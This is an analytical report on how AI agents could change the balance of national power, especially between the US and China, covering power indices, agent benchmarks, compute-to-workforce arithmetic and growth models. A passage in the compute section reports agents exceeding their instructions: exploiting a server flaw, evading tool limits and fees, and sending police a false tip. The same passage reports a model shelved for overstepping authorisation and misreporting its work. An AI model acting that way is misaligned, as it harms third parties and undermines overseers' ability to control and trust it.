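# AI Agents and National Power: How Autonomous AI Could Shift the Balance Between States

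## What national power is and what AI agents add to it

National power is the resources a state can draw on to get what it wants from other states, together with its ability to use them. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain which states win wars, attract allies and set the terms of trade. They call the distribution of power among states the balance of power. For most of modern history, these resources were people, land, industry and armed forces. AI agents may now belong on that list. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and making its own decisions along the way. A state that can run many of them gains workers it did not have to raise, train or recruit. Governments, think tanks and AI companies disagree about how much this will shift the balance of power, especially between the United States and China, the two leading countries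 in AI.

### Resources, outcomes and relative strength

A state's "power" can mean the resources it has, such as its economy, army and scientists, or whether it gets its way. States with more resources often don't get their way. The United States, for example, had vastly more resources than North Vietnam and still failed to achieve its aims there. Governments care more about outcomes, but analysts can observe them only after the event, and outcomes also depend on luck, skill and how much each side wanted to win. Most measures of power therefore count resources, although some states achieve more with theirs than others.

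Only relative strength matters between rivals. If agents doubled the output of both the United States and China, people in both countries would be richer, but neither government would find it any easier to coerce the other. The balance shifts only if one side gains more, gains sooner, or makes better use of the same gain. A forecast of how much AI will add to the world economy is therefore of little help here unless it includes each country's share.

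### Three ways to measure power

The most widely used measure of national power in academic work is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. Its data come from Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, which has annual figures for every state from 1816 to 2022. CINC has six indicators: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military expenditure. A state's score is the average of its shares of the world total on each indicator, so a state with a tenth of the world total on all six scores 0.1. Because it uses shares, CINC measures a state's power relative to other states. Its weakness is that it counts inputs as achievements, so a government could raise its score by making enemies and then building a huge army to fight them.

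Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, is simpler and more up to date, but like CINC, it has the fault of being a gross figure. A large, poor country may have a large GDP but spend nearly all of it feeding, housing and policing its own people, leaving little for use abroad. Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42 even though China's economy was larger.

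The political scientist Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), argued for measuring net resources instead, meaning a country's assets minus its liabilities. Nobody has full balance sheets for many countries over many decades, so he used GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a stand-in. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* traces the idea to the economic historian Paul Bairoch, who suggested that a nation's strength lay in some combination of the two. GDP measures the size of the economy, and GDP per head roughly indicates how much of it is surplus. GDP per head also serves as a proxy for military efficiency, according to a contributor to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of a book by Beckley.

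The calculation for the United States and China, with rounded figures for 2025 at market exchange rates, runs as follows.

| | United States | China | US figure ÷ China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $31 trillion | $19.5 trillion | 1.6 |
| GDP per head | $90,000 | $13,900 | 6.5 |
| GDP × GDP per head (trillions × thousands) | 2,790 | 271 | 10.3 |

The American lead is modest by GDP but about ten to one by Beckley's measure. The ten-to-one figure depends heavily on the exchange rate. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China, Chinese GDP is about $41 trillion, or some $29,000 per head, and the American lead by Beckley's measure falls to a little over two to one. Market rates are better for valuing imported goods, while parity rates are better for soldiers' pay and home-built ships, so the right figure for military purposes is probably somewhere in between.

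The formula, GDP times GDP per head, equals GDP squared divided by population. If agents raised a country's output by 10 percent and its population stayed the same, its score would rise by 21 percent.

### What an agent is

A chatbot answers a message, and a person then judges the answer and does whatever comes next. An agent starts with a goal, such as finding and repairing a fault in a program. It reads the files, runs the program, observes the error, changes the code and runs it again until the program works or the budget runs out. Much of the difference lies outside the model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, describes combining a model with a "scaffold", software that gives the model tools and manages the loop of actions and results. The same model can work as a chatbot in one setting and as an agent in another.

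A chatbot makes an existing worker faster, so a country's benefit from chatbots depends on how many workers it has. The benefit from agents depends more on how many copies the country's computers can run at once. People still have to set the agents' goals and check their results, which limits the benefit, but how much it does so is one of the main points in dispute.

METR's standard measure of agents is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a large set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and an agent typically finishes those it can do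 several times faster than a person. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase them tenfold in a year.

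A 27-hour horizon represents less ordinary work than the figure suggests. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, that the human comparison is a newcomer without knowledge of the project, and that agents do notably worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. These results put the length of task that agents complete half the time somewhere around two to four hours, roughly a tenth of the benchmark figure. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring the training of models to 25 percent for writing the code that serves them to users.

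Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in real workplaces, and that the gap is widening. He is right about the current level of ability, but the growth is harder to dismiss. In the seven months after March, OpenAI's success rate doubled from 23 percent on the two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled from 13 percent on the longer ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for error in the human timings, and also found the trend more certain than the level. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A government planning around agents should trust the trend more than any particular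 number of hours, and should expect agents' performance on the messy parts of its own work to lag behind the benchmark.

### From capital and electricity to labour

The central claim about AI agents and national power is that agents turn capital and electricity into labour. Until now, a state that wanted more engineers or intelligence analysts had to educate them, which takes about two decades from birth, or attract them from abroad. Money could speed this up only a little. If agents can do much of the same work, a state can buy chips, build data centres and power stations, and have more of that labour within a few years. Its population and supply of trained staff would then limit it less.

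*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, argues that scientific progress has always needed people, and that this need set the pace of discovery, required massive investment and made large efforts partly visible to other states. The paper leaves open how far AI will reduce that need. It also gives an example of technology easing a different kind of constraint. Germany depended on natural saltpetre for its explosives until the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia greatly reduced that dependence.

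There is some evidence that agents already stand in for staff, at least in one unusual workplace. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. These agents are expensive. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but a state that wants agents for a large workforce will still need a great deal of capital. Agents can also replace staff only in work that a person could do at a computer. They affect physical work, such as loading ships, holding ground or welding hulls, only through better robots or better designs.

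If the claim holds, the usual measures of power would fail in different ways, and CINC would be the least accurate. Three of its six indicators (total population, urban population and military personnel) count people, so half the score would not change if a state acquired the equivalent of several million analysts and programmers. Energy consumption would rise with the new data centres, but CINC counts a unit of electricity the same whether a data centre or an old smelter uses it. Steel production would hardly change.

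GDP would capture more of the work agents do, with two gaps. National accounts value work at the price someone pays, so if competition makes agents cheap, a huge increase in work may appear as a small increase in spending. They also value most government services at cost, so an intelligence agency that did ten times as much with the same budget would add nothing extra to GDP. Beckley's formula has both gaps, though it rightly gives credit for output that grows without population. Its particular weakness is that a rich country that rents all its agents from foreign companies scores the same as an equally rich one with its own chips and models, even though a supplier could cut off the first country in a crisis. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking computing capacity directly, for instance through national inference compute, the sustained rate at which a country can deliver model output of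 a given quality.

### From capability to power

A country can have excellent agents and get little power from them. This point is central to *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, exists or soon will. Even then, it concludes, building AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. The state would have to apply AGI to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and in some cases the conversion into power might not work. This caution applies more strongly to today's agents, which fail at more than half of some kinds of research work.

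CNAS proposes five ways AGI could change a state's power. The report describes its method as informed speculation, so the list is best read as a set of possibilities. Pruet and colleagues offer three pathways, which only partly overlap with these five.

| CNAS mechanism | Nearest pathway in Pruet and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity | Changes in the resources essential for national power |
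| Consolidated influence over the global information environment | No close match |
| New military capabilities | Changes in deterrence and the ability to project force |
| Large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI acts against its operators' intentions | No match |
| Downstream political effects | Partial match: shocks to employment, under resources |
| No close match | Changes in the ability to understand the competitive environment |

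Pruet and colleagues consider what a state can learn, including whether AI will be able to work out an adversary's secrets from public information. They deliberately leave out AI's effects on perception and trust, whereas CNAS considers how a state can shape what others perceive. A larger difference is that two of the CNAS mechanisms can easily make a state weaker. A government that loses control of its AI, or whose society is destabilized by rapid change, may end up with less power than a rival that moved more slowly. Counting only the benefits would therefore overstate what the leading state gains.

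The people Pruet and colleagues interviewed had a more everyday worry about adoption. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it, and compared the present position to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. Pruet and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI had not yet changed the foundations of any nation's power, either because the models were not good enough or because nobody had found the right way to use them. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the institutions that would have to use them change more slowly.

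Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the ability to build advanced models, and the best understanding of them, are found mainly in private companies. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. This can cause friction, and Segal gives the example of the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while the company's Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran. If national power is defined as the resources a state can draw on, a company's agents count only as far as the government can buy their use, or persuade or compel the company to provide them.

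## How computing capacity becomes a workforce of agents

An agent works only while a chip is generating its next words. A country's supply of agents therefore depends first on its accelerators, the specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), that train and run AI models. Estimating how many agents a given number of chips can run takes only simple arithmetic, but most of the inputs are company secrets or vary with the kind of work the agents do.

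### A worked example

AI models write in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word. An agent uses tokens for everything it does, including reasoning about a problem and sending commands to tools. Using a trained model to produce tokens is called inference. The first input in the illustrative example below comes from Pruet and colleagues, who roughly estimated in February 2026 that the United States had more than five million GPUs dedicated to AI. The other inputs are round numbers that show the method.

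| Step | Input | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 5 million | 5 million chips |
| Share that runs agents | 20% | 1 million chips |
| Utilisation, the share of time a chip is busy | 50% | 500,000 chips busy at any moment |
| Output of a busy chip | 500 tokens per second | 250 million tokens per second |
| Output that one agent needs | 50 tokens per second | 5 million agents at once |
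| Hours in a year, against a person's working year | 8,760 against 2,000 | 22 million worker-years a year |

The last line assumes human parity, meaning that an agent produces as much in an hour as a skilled person does. Agents can run through nights and weekends, so at parity each one does the work of about 4.4 employees.

The speed of each agent matters less than it seems. At 25 tokens per second the same chips would run ten million agents, each doing half as much. What counts is how many tokens an hour of human work takes, which in the example is 50 × 3,600, or 180,000. The whole calculation then reduces to one line:

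worker-years = (tokens per second × 31.5 million seconds in a year) ÷ (tokens per hour of human work × 2,000 hours)

A tenfold error in any input would change the estimate to 2.2 million or 220 million worker-years, and two such errors in the same direction would change it a hundredfold. The share of chips and the utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent, so higher values for them could raise the total at most fivefold and twofold, respectively. Any larger increase would have to come from more chips, faster chips or agents that use less computing power.

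### Replacing the round numbers

Companies rarely disclose how much of their computing runs agents. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that 44 percent of OpenAI's compute went to inference, including ordinary chat, when GPT-5 was new. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, cite a figure of nearly 70 percent for training's recent share of AI data-centre capacity, which leaves about 30 percent for inference. Krejsa and von Davier (2025), in *Agents of Change*, report that experts already attributed a growing majority of AI's electricity use to inference. The illustrative 20 percent for agents is below all three inference shares. It will probably rise, because agents use far more tokens than chat does. Quartz (2026) reports that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found agentic coding consumes 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat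 and code reasoning.

Clancy and Naugle use a utilisation rate of 40 percent for chips that serve models. The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) uses 50 percent because a cloud service has to keep spare capacity for its busiest hours.

Output per chip has the widest range of all. A model first reads an agent's whole context (its instructions, files and earlier steps) and then writes its reply one token at a time. The chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast the model reads, while memory speed usually limits how fast it writes, because for every token the chip has to fetch both the model and a stored record of the context. If a chip serves many agents at once, it can fetch the model once for all of them, but it has to fetch each agent's record separately, and that record grows as the session gets longer.

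Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the 3.4 million NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs sold by the end of 2025 could write if they all ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. Epoch tuned its estimates against 111 real runs of Kimi K2.6's near-identical predecessor. With contexts of 8,000 tokens, the GPUs could write 20 billion tokens per second, or about 5,900 each. That fell to 6 billion, or 1,800 each, with contexts of 25,000 tokens, which is typical for coding agents, and to half a billion, or 150 each, with 128,000 tokens, which long coding sessions easily reach.

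AgentPerf, a benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, provides a separate check. According to the company's *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the test measures how many agents a system can serve at once by replaying recorded coding sessions, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens and simulated waits for tools. NVIDIA reports that one GB300, its newer Blackwell GPU, served 57.5 agents at 30 tokens per second each. That is about 1,700 tokens per second in total, very close to Epoch's figure for contexts of similar length. An H200, from the previous generation, served only 1.4 agents.

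Tuning may explain part of that gap. NVIDIA supplied the settings for its new chip, while the testers configured the H200 themselves, and Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) cautions that the older chip may have more room to improve. Even so, a national fleet of mixed age will produce far less than the same number of new chips. The strongest closed models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, which would further lower the output per chip. The illustrative 500 tokens per second looks low for new chips on typical agent work, and high for old chips or very long sessions.

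The same tests show that an operator can run more agents by running each one more slowly. The news site Forkast gives 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 at 20 tokens per second per agent, while NVIDIA gives 61,400 at 30 tokens per second. Both work out to about 1.8 million tokens per second per megawatt, so total output barely changes. At the higher speed, five million agents would need about 80 megawatts of GB300s or 1,900 megawatts of H200s. These figures cover only the accelerators and their memory, so a real data centre would also need power for cooling, networking and ordinary processors.

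Epoch used two methods to convert tokens into human work in its estimate for OpenAI. The first starts from the speed of human thought, roughly 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 30,000 an hour. The second uses METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. The second method is the better guide because it counts the tokens a model uses on a job, whereas the first assumes that a model's token accomplishes as much as a token of human thought. The example's figure of 180,000 tokens is near the low end of the METR range.

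| Input | Value in the example | Sourced value | Source | Worker-years if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share running agents | 20% | At most 44% (all inference at OpenAI) | Epoch AI | At most 48 million |
| Utilisation | 50% | 40% | Clancy and Naugle | 18 million |
| Tokens per second per chip | 500 | 150 to 5,900 | Epoch AI | 6.6 million to 258 million |
| Tokens per hour of human work | 180,000 | 1 million to 100,000 | Epoch AI | 4 million to 39 million |

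Published totals vary just as widely. Epoch's median estimate for OpenAI was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million, and it covered only tasks that AI could already do. 01.me estimated 6.8 million for the entire world in early 2026, assuming that each worker needs 100 tokens per second. OpenAI cannot have had more agents than the whole world had some months later, so at least one of these figures is well off. The arithmetic supports only a rough estimate in the millions or tens of millions.

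Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size rises 3.4-fold a year, or tenfold in under two years. A single generation of chips may bring a larger gain for some kinds of work. In NVIDIA's own tests, which the research firm SemiAnalysis had yet to review, the new Vera Rubin system delivered up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt when serving each user at 160 tokens per second. Epoch's proxies suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year. If that continues, a government that has not reserved capacity will have to outbid software companies for it.

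### From nominal to usable labour

These worker-year figures assume that every attempt succeeds. Failed attempts also use tokens, so an agent that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average to finish a task. In October, OpenAI reported a 46 percent success rate on research tasks of two to four hours. At that rate, a finished task takes 2.2 attempts on average, which reduces 22 million worker-years to about 10 million. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that each new attempt is equally likely to succeed, but an agent that fails a task will often fail it again for the same reason.

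Checking an agent's work is a bigger burden than having it retry. Suppose a person needs an hour to brief an agent and check its result on a task that would take the person three hours. At a 46 percent success rate, each finished task takes 2.2 hours of the person's time on average, so the agent saves about 50 minutes. If briefing and checking took more than about 1.4 hours, the person would finish sooner working alone. Agents are most useful where a program can do the checking, as in much of software development, because human time per attempt falls close to zero.

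On a national scale, the supply of skilled supervisors, rather than chips, can become the limit on how much work agents do. If every ten hours of agent work took one hour of skilled supervision, 22 million worker-years would require 2.2 million full-time supervisors, whom the state would have to train and recruit.

Another drawback is that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting round a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

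In most of these cases, the model failed to stop. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool during an evaluation. It found a script on the server that would return any file, read the script's own code, and used a flaw in it to finish its calculations on the university's machine. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not cover submitting forms.

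The police had marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. But the time it took to discover it should worry anyone planning to run millions of agents. The model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic found it on 28 September, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Looking for such events is a huge job. In an earlier investigation, Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' activity for cases in which they had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

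OpenAI ran into the same problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle more complex tasks with less human help. It shelved the model in September 2026, ahead of a planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. These results are probably related, because an agent needs persistence to finish long tasks but can exceed its authority if it persists when it should stop. A model that misreports its work also slows down checking, which is already the expensive part.

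These incidents reduce output mainly through the precautions that follow, because they are rare relative to the number of runs. They do not provide a percentage for the formula. Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. OpenAI now monitors the full record of every internal run of GPT-6 Astra and similar models, including their reasoning, and a model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. Automated monitors also use compute. A defence ministry would presumably want stricter controls than either company, and so would get fewer useful hours from the same chips.

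### Measuring a nation's capacity

Pruet and colleagues want governments to track National Inference Compute, the rate of model output, which can be calculated with the same arithmetic. In the worked example, the 250 million tokens per second is the portion of National Inference Compute that goes to agents. This rate is a better measure than a count of chips because it already includes the chips' speed and utilisation.

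A measure of this capacity still needs a specified workload and level of quality before anyone could use it to compare countries. The workload matters because, by Epoch's figures, the same GPUs generate 40 times as many tokens in short sessions as in very long ones. Quality matters because a country without access to the best models might have plenty of capacity at last year's standard and none at this year's, so a useful statistic would be a series of figures, one for each level of quality. Operators can also trade quantity for quality, because models can complete many tasks with a large reasoning budget that they fail with a small one. Counting standard tasks completed per day would solve most of these problems, if governments could agree on the tasks.

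Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to direct computing to a national purpose and that capacity coming online. Pruet and colleagues propose it because a country may have a great deal of computing spread among private firms and be unable to use it in a crisis. Suppose one country can bring ten units of computing online after twelve months, and its rival can bring one unit online after one month. The rival will have done more total work until just over thirteen months after the decision, so it would have the advantage in a shorter crisis despite having a tenth of the computing.

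"Online" is hard to define. A government might gain legal control of chips within days, then need months to load its data, get staff security clearances and approve models for classified networks. The delay would also differ between the first thousand chips and the last million. A government could measure its own delay by running drills, but would have to guess at its rival's.

### Counting AI like aircraft

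Clancy and Naugle take a broader approach. They model AI sovereignty, or how far a nation independently controls its AI, at three scales: the cabinet of 32 accelerators, the data centre and the nation. Growth at each scale creates shortages of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers, which prompt investment that arrives after a delay. A nation with plenty of chips can therefore stall because it lacks power or cooling. Rivals can add to each other's shortages. The model is a qualitative diagram of causes, with no fitted numbers, meant to show where a state might intervene.

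From it they derive four measures of national power in agentic AI:

1. the computing available to run agents, in zettaFLOPS (a zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ arithmetic operations per second);
2. the number of frontier models in the current generation;
3. the number in the last three generations;
4. the number in all generations.

Clancy and Naugle base their approach on air power. Analysts sort jet fighters into generations, and a small fifth-generation fleet would do well against a larger second-generation one. Clancy and Naugle treat agentic AI as the first generation of its kind. Their power measures count foreign models that a nation has acquired, as an air force counts imported jets. Separate ratios show what share of the computing and of the models is the nation's own, which addresses the weakness of GDP-based measures for countries that rent their agents from abroad.

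The air force analogy works well for dependence on suppliers and for the way quality can beat numbers, but badly for counting models. An air force needs many aircraft because each can be in only one place, but one good model can run as a million copies, so a country with a single excellent model may be better off than one with six mediocre models. Old models also lose their value faster than old aircraft, since small, cheap new ones soon match them. Clancy and Naugle say they set the number of models in a generation "arbitrarily" at five, and they give no rule for combining the four measures when one country leads in computing and another in models.

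Their first measure matters most, because the model assumes that total zettaFLOPS determine both sovereignty and national power. But operations per second are a poor guide to agent labour. According to Epoch's specifications, a rack of GB300s performs 50 percent more operations per second than a rack of the older GB200s but moves data from memory at the same speed. Much of that advantage would disappear on long sessions, where memory speed is the bottleneck.

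Clancy and Naugle try to correct for this by assuming that chips deliver only about 10 percent of their theoretical operations, within a possible range of 1 to 30 percent. With 40 percent uptime, one unit of theoretical capacity should yield 0.04 units. Their worked example omits the 10 percent and arrives at 0.4, which is ten times too high. When they checked the method against real models, their estimates ranged from 0.69 to 1.76 times the reported training times. That is reasonable accuracy for training, but it is little evidence that the method works for running agents.

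Epoch shows that counting operations can be very misleading. Dividing OpenAI's daily inference operations by the number that a human brain is thought to perform gives the equivalent of about 100,000 workers, roughly one-seventieth of Epoch's median estimate from tokens. Neither method includes the people who direct and check the agents, and both would miss agents that run outside the large data centres. Krejsa and von Davier expect cheap open-weight models to move some of this work to company servers, laptops and phones, which a national count of accelerators would probably not include.

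## Economic growth and the spread of agents through an economy

How much agents add to a country's output depends mainly on how easily they can replace people and on adoption, meaning how widely and how well the economy uses them. Knowing how many agents its chips can run is therefore not enough for a government to predict the gain. Economists estimate such effects with a production function, a formula that relates output to the machines, technology and labour used to produce it.

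### From agent labour to output

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, takes a formula that economists have used for decades and adds agents to it:

output = capital^α × (technology × effective labour)^(1 − α)

effective labour = human labour + η × agent labour

The exponent α (alpha) is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly 0.3 in many textbook examples. Capital here means buildings, vehicles and machines other than AI. The factor η (eta) is the productivity of an agent relative to a person, so if η is 0.5, two agents add as much labour as one worker.

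Suppose a country doubles its effective labour while its capital stays the same. Output rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.62. The population has not changed, so output per head also rises by 62 percent. The increase is less than double because twice as much labour now shares the same buildings and machines. If investors then double the capital as well, output reaches twice its original level.

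In the earlier worked example, the United States had 22 million worker-years of agent labour a year, compared with roughly 160 million people in work. By Sytsma's formula, that would raise effective labour by 14 percent and output by 9 percent. Allowing for failed attempts cuts the agent labour to about 10 million worker-years and the output gain to about 4 percent, before subtracting the time people spend supervising agents.

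We can also use the formula to compare countries. Suppose two countries are alike except that the first has as much agent labour as human labour, while the second has a quarter as much. The first has 2 units of effective labour per worker and the second has 1.25, so the first produces 39 percent more.

All of these results depend on the plus sign in the second line, which assumes that agents can do every job people do, at some fixed rate of exchange. Sytsma makes this assumption because the report is about AGI, and acknowledges that the assumption overstates how far AI can replace people in the near term.

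### When people become the bottleneck

Much work needs several kinds of labour at once. Agents might design a bridge in an afternoon, but the bridge still needs surveyors, welders and an official to approve it. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can swap one input for another. When it is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the inputs are complements and the scarcer one limits output.

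With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on human and agent work, the formula is:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ human labour + 0.5 ÷ agent labour)

The table starts with one unit of each and then adds agents while the number of people stays the same.

| Agent labour | Output if agents replace people perfectly | Output at an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.82 |
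| 100 | 50.5 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

The share of work that agents can do limits how much they can raise output. If they can do half of it, even unlimited agents only double output, and most of that gain comes from the first ten units. If they can do only 2 percent, unlimited agents raise output by about 2 percent. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that existing technology could, in theory, automate activities that take up 57 percent of American working hours. If hours are a fair guide to each task's weight in output, the limit would be about 2.3 times current output, or about 1.8 times with fixed capital.

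*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the whole American economy around this idea. Output in the model consists of many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Within a task, a machine can replace a person completely, as in Sytsma's formula. Across tasks, the elasticity of substitution is below 1, so every task is essential and the "weak links" limit total output. Economic growth comes from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

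Jones and Tonetti's estimates for the past fit this account. On the tasks that machines do, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of the growth between then and 2023 in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. However, Jones and Tonetti used an AI research tool to judge which tasks firms had automated in each year, a shaky measurement that they call "heroic".

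In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In a second, AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, and income becomes infinite around 2060. The infinite income shouldn't be taken literally, but the simulation indicates that weak links delay an explosion in growth without ruling it out. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only once machines perform the vast majority of the weak-link tasks.

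Other economists think this could happen sooner. The literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that Davidson and colleagues found explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, so the two groups disagree mainly about speed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to whether they treat bottlenecks as a serious constraint. The rapid growth in agents' time horizons is evidence for faster automation of computer work, but much weaker evidence about nursing or construction.

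Sytsma found that when agents replace people imperfectly, people hold back the gains at first, but this effect fades as agents take over more of the work. That analysis covers only elasticities of substitution above 1. Below 1, the same formula gives the opposite result, and each additional agent adds less than the one before. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, though it comes from earlier kinds of machine.

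A limit on output would still leave room for a large shift in power between a country that adopted agents and a rival that did not. Beckley measures power as GDP squared divided by population, so a country that doubled its output with the same population would quadruple its score.

### What firms and statisticians have measured

So far the measured effects are small. American businesses outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts average growth since late 2019 at 2.2 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. The improvement began before firms had agents or even useful chatbots.

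Economists at the Federal Reserve doubt that AI explains much of the pickup in U.S. productivity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, concluded from data up to about June that AI's effect on total productivity was small and that the pickup probably had older causes. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries using more AI had grown faster, but that a few industries accounted for most of the national gain and AI adoption explained little of it.

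Executives are more optimistic. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 US executives, more than half of whose firms had invested in AI. According to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, executives on average credited AI with raising labour productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025 and expected a gain of 3.0 percent in 2026. A gain of 1.8 percent across the economy would be most of a normal year's growth, which is hard to reconcile with the Federal Reserve findings. In an August summary, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), the same researchers describe adoption as "widespread but shallow" and note that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive.

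The survey also suggests how shallow adoption is. The median firm had 118 employees and expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026. At list prices, that would pay for about fifteen days of agent use at the median OpenAI researcher's October rate.

Controlled studies of single tasks often find larger gains than these. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, suggests that this is because the studies use narrow, well-defined tasks, prompt people to use AI and often train them. Few workplaces do all three. Joël Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, told the Canadian broadcaster Global News that firms first use a new technology as a direct replacement within their old way of working, which helps only a little, and that the large gains come when they redesign the work. For example, Barnes & Noble used the internet to track its stock, while Amazon used it to rethink how to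 sell books.

Building data centres is a separate source of growth, but it adds less to GDP than the amount spent on it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the build-out had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the boom in share prices brought the estimate to about 0.6 percent. Furman also sees signs that AI has raised productivity but calls them debatable and not large.

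Forecasts for the next decade vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points. The Canadian bank BMO reports that most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 points a year to labour productivity. Anthropic, which sells AI, first estimated 1.8 points, then lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2.

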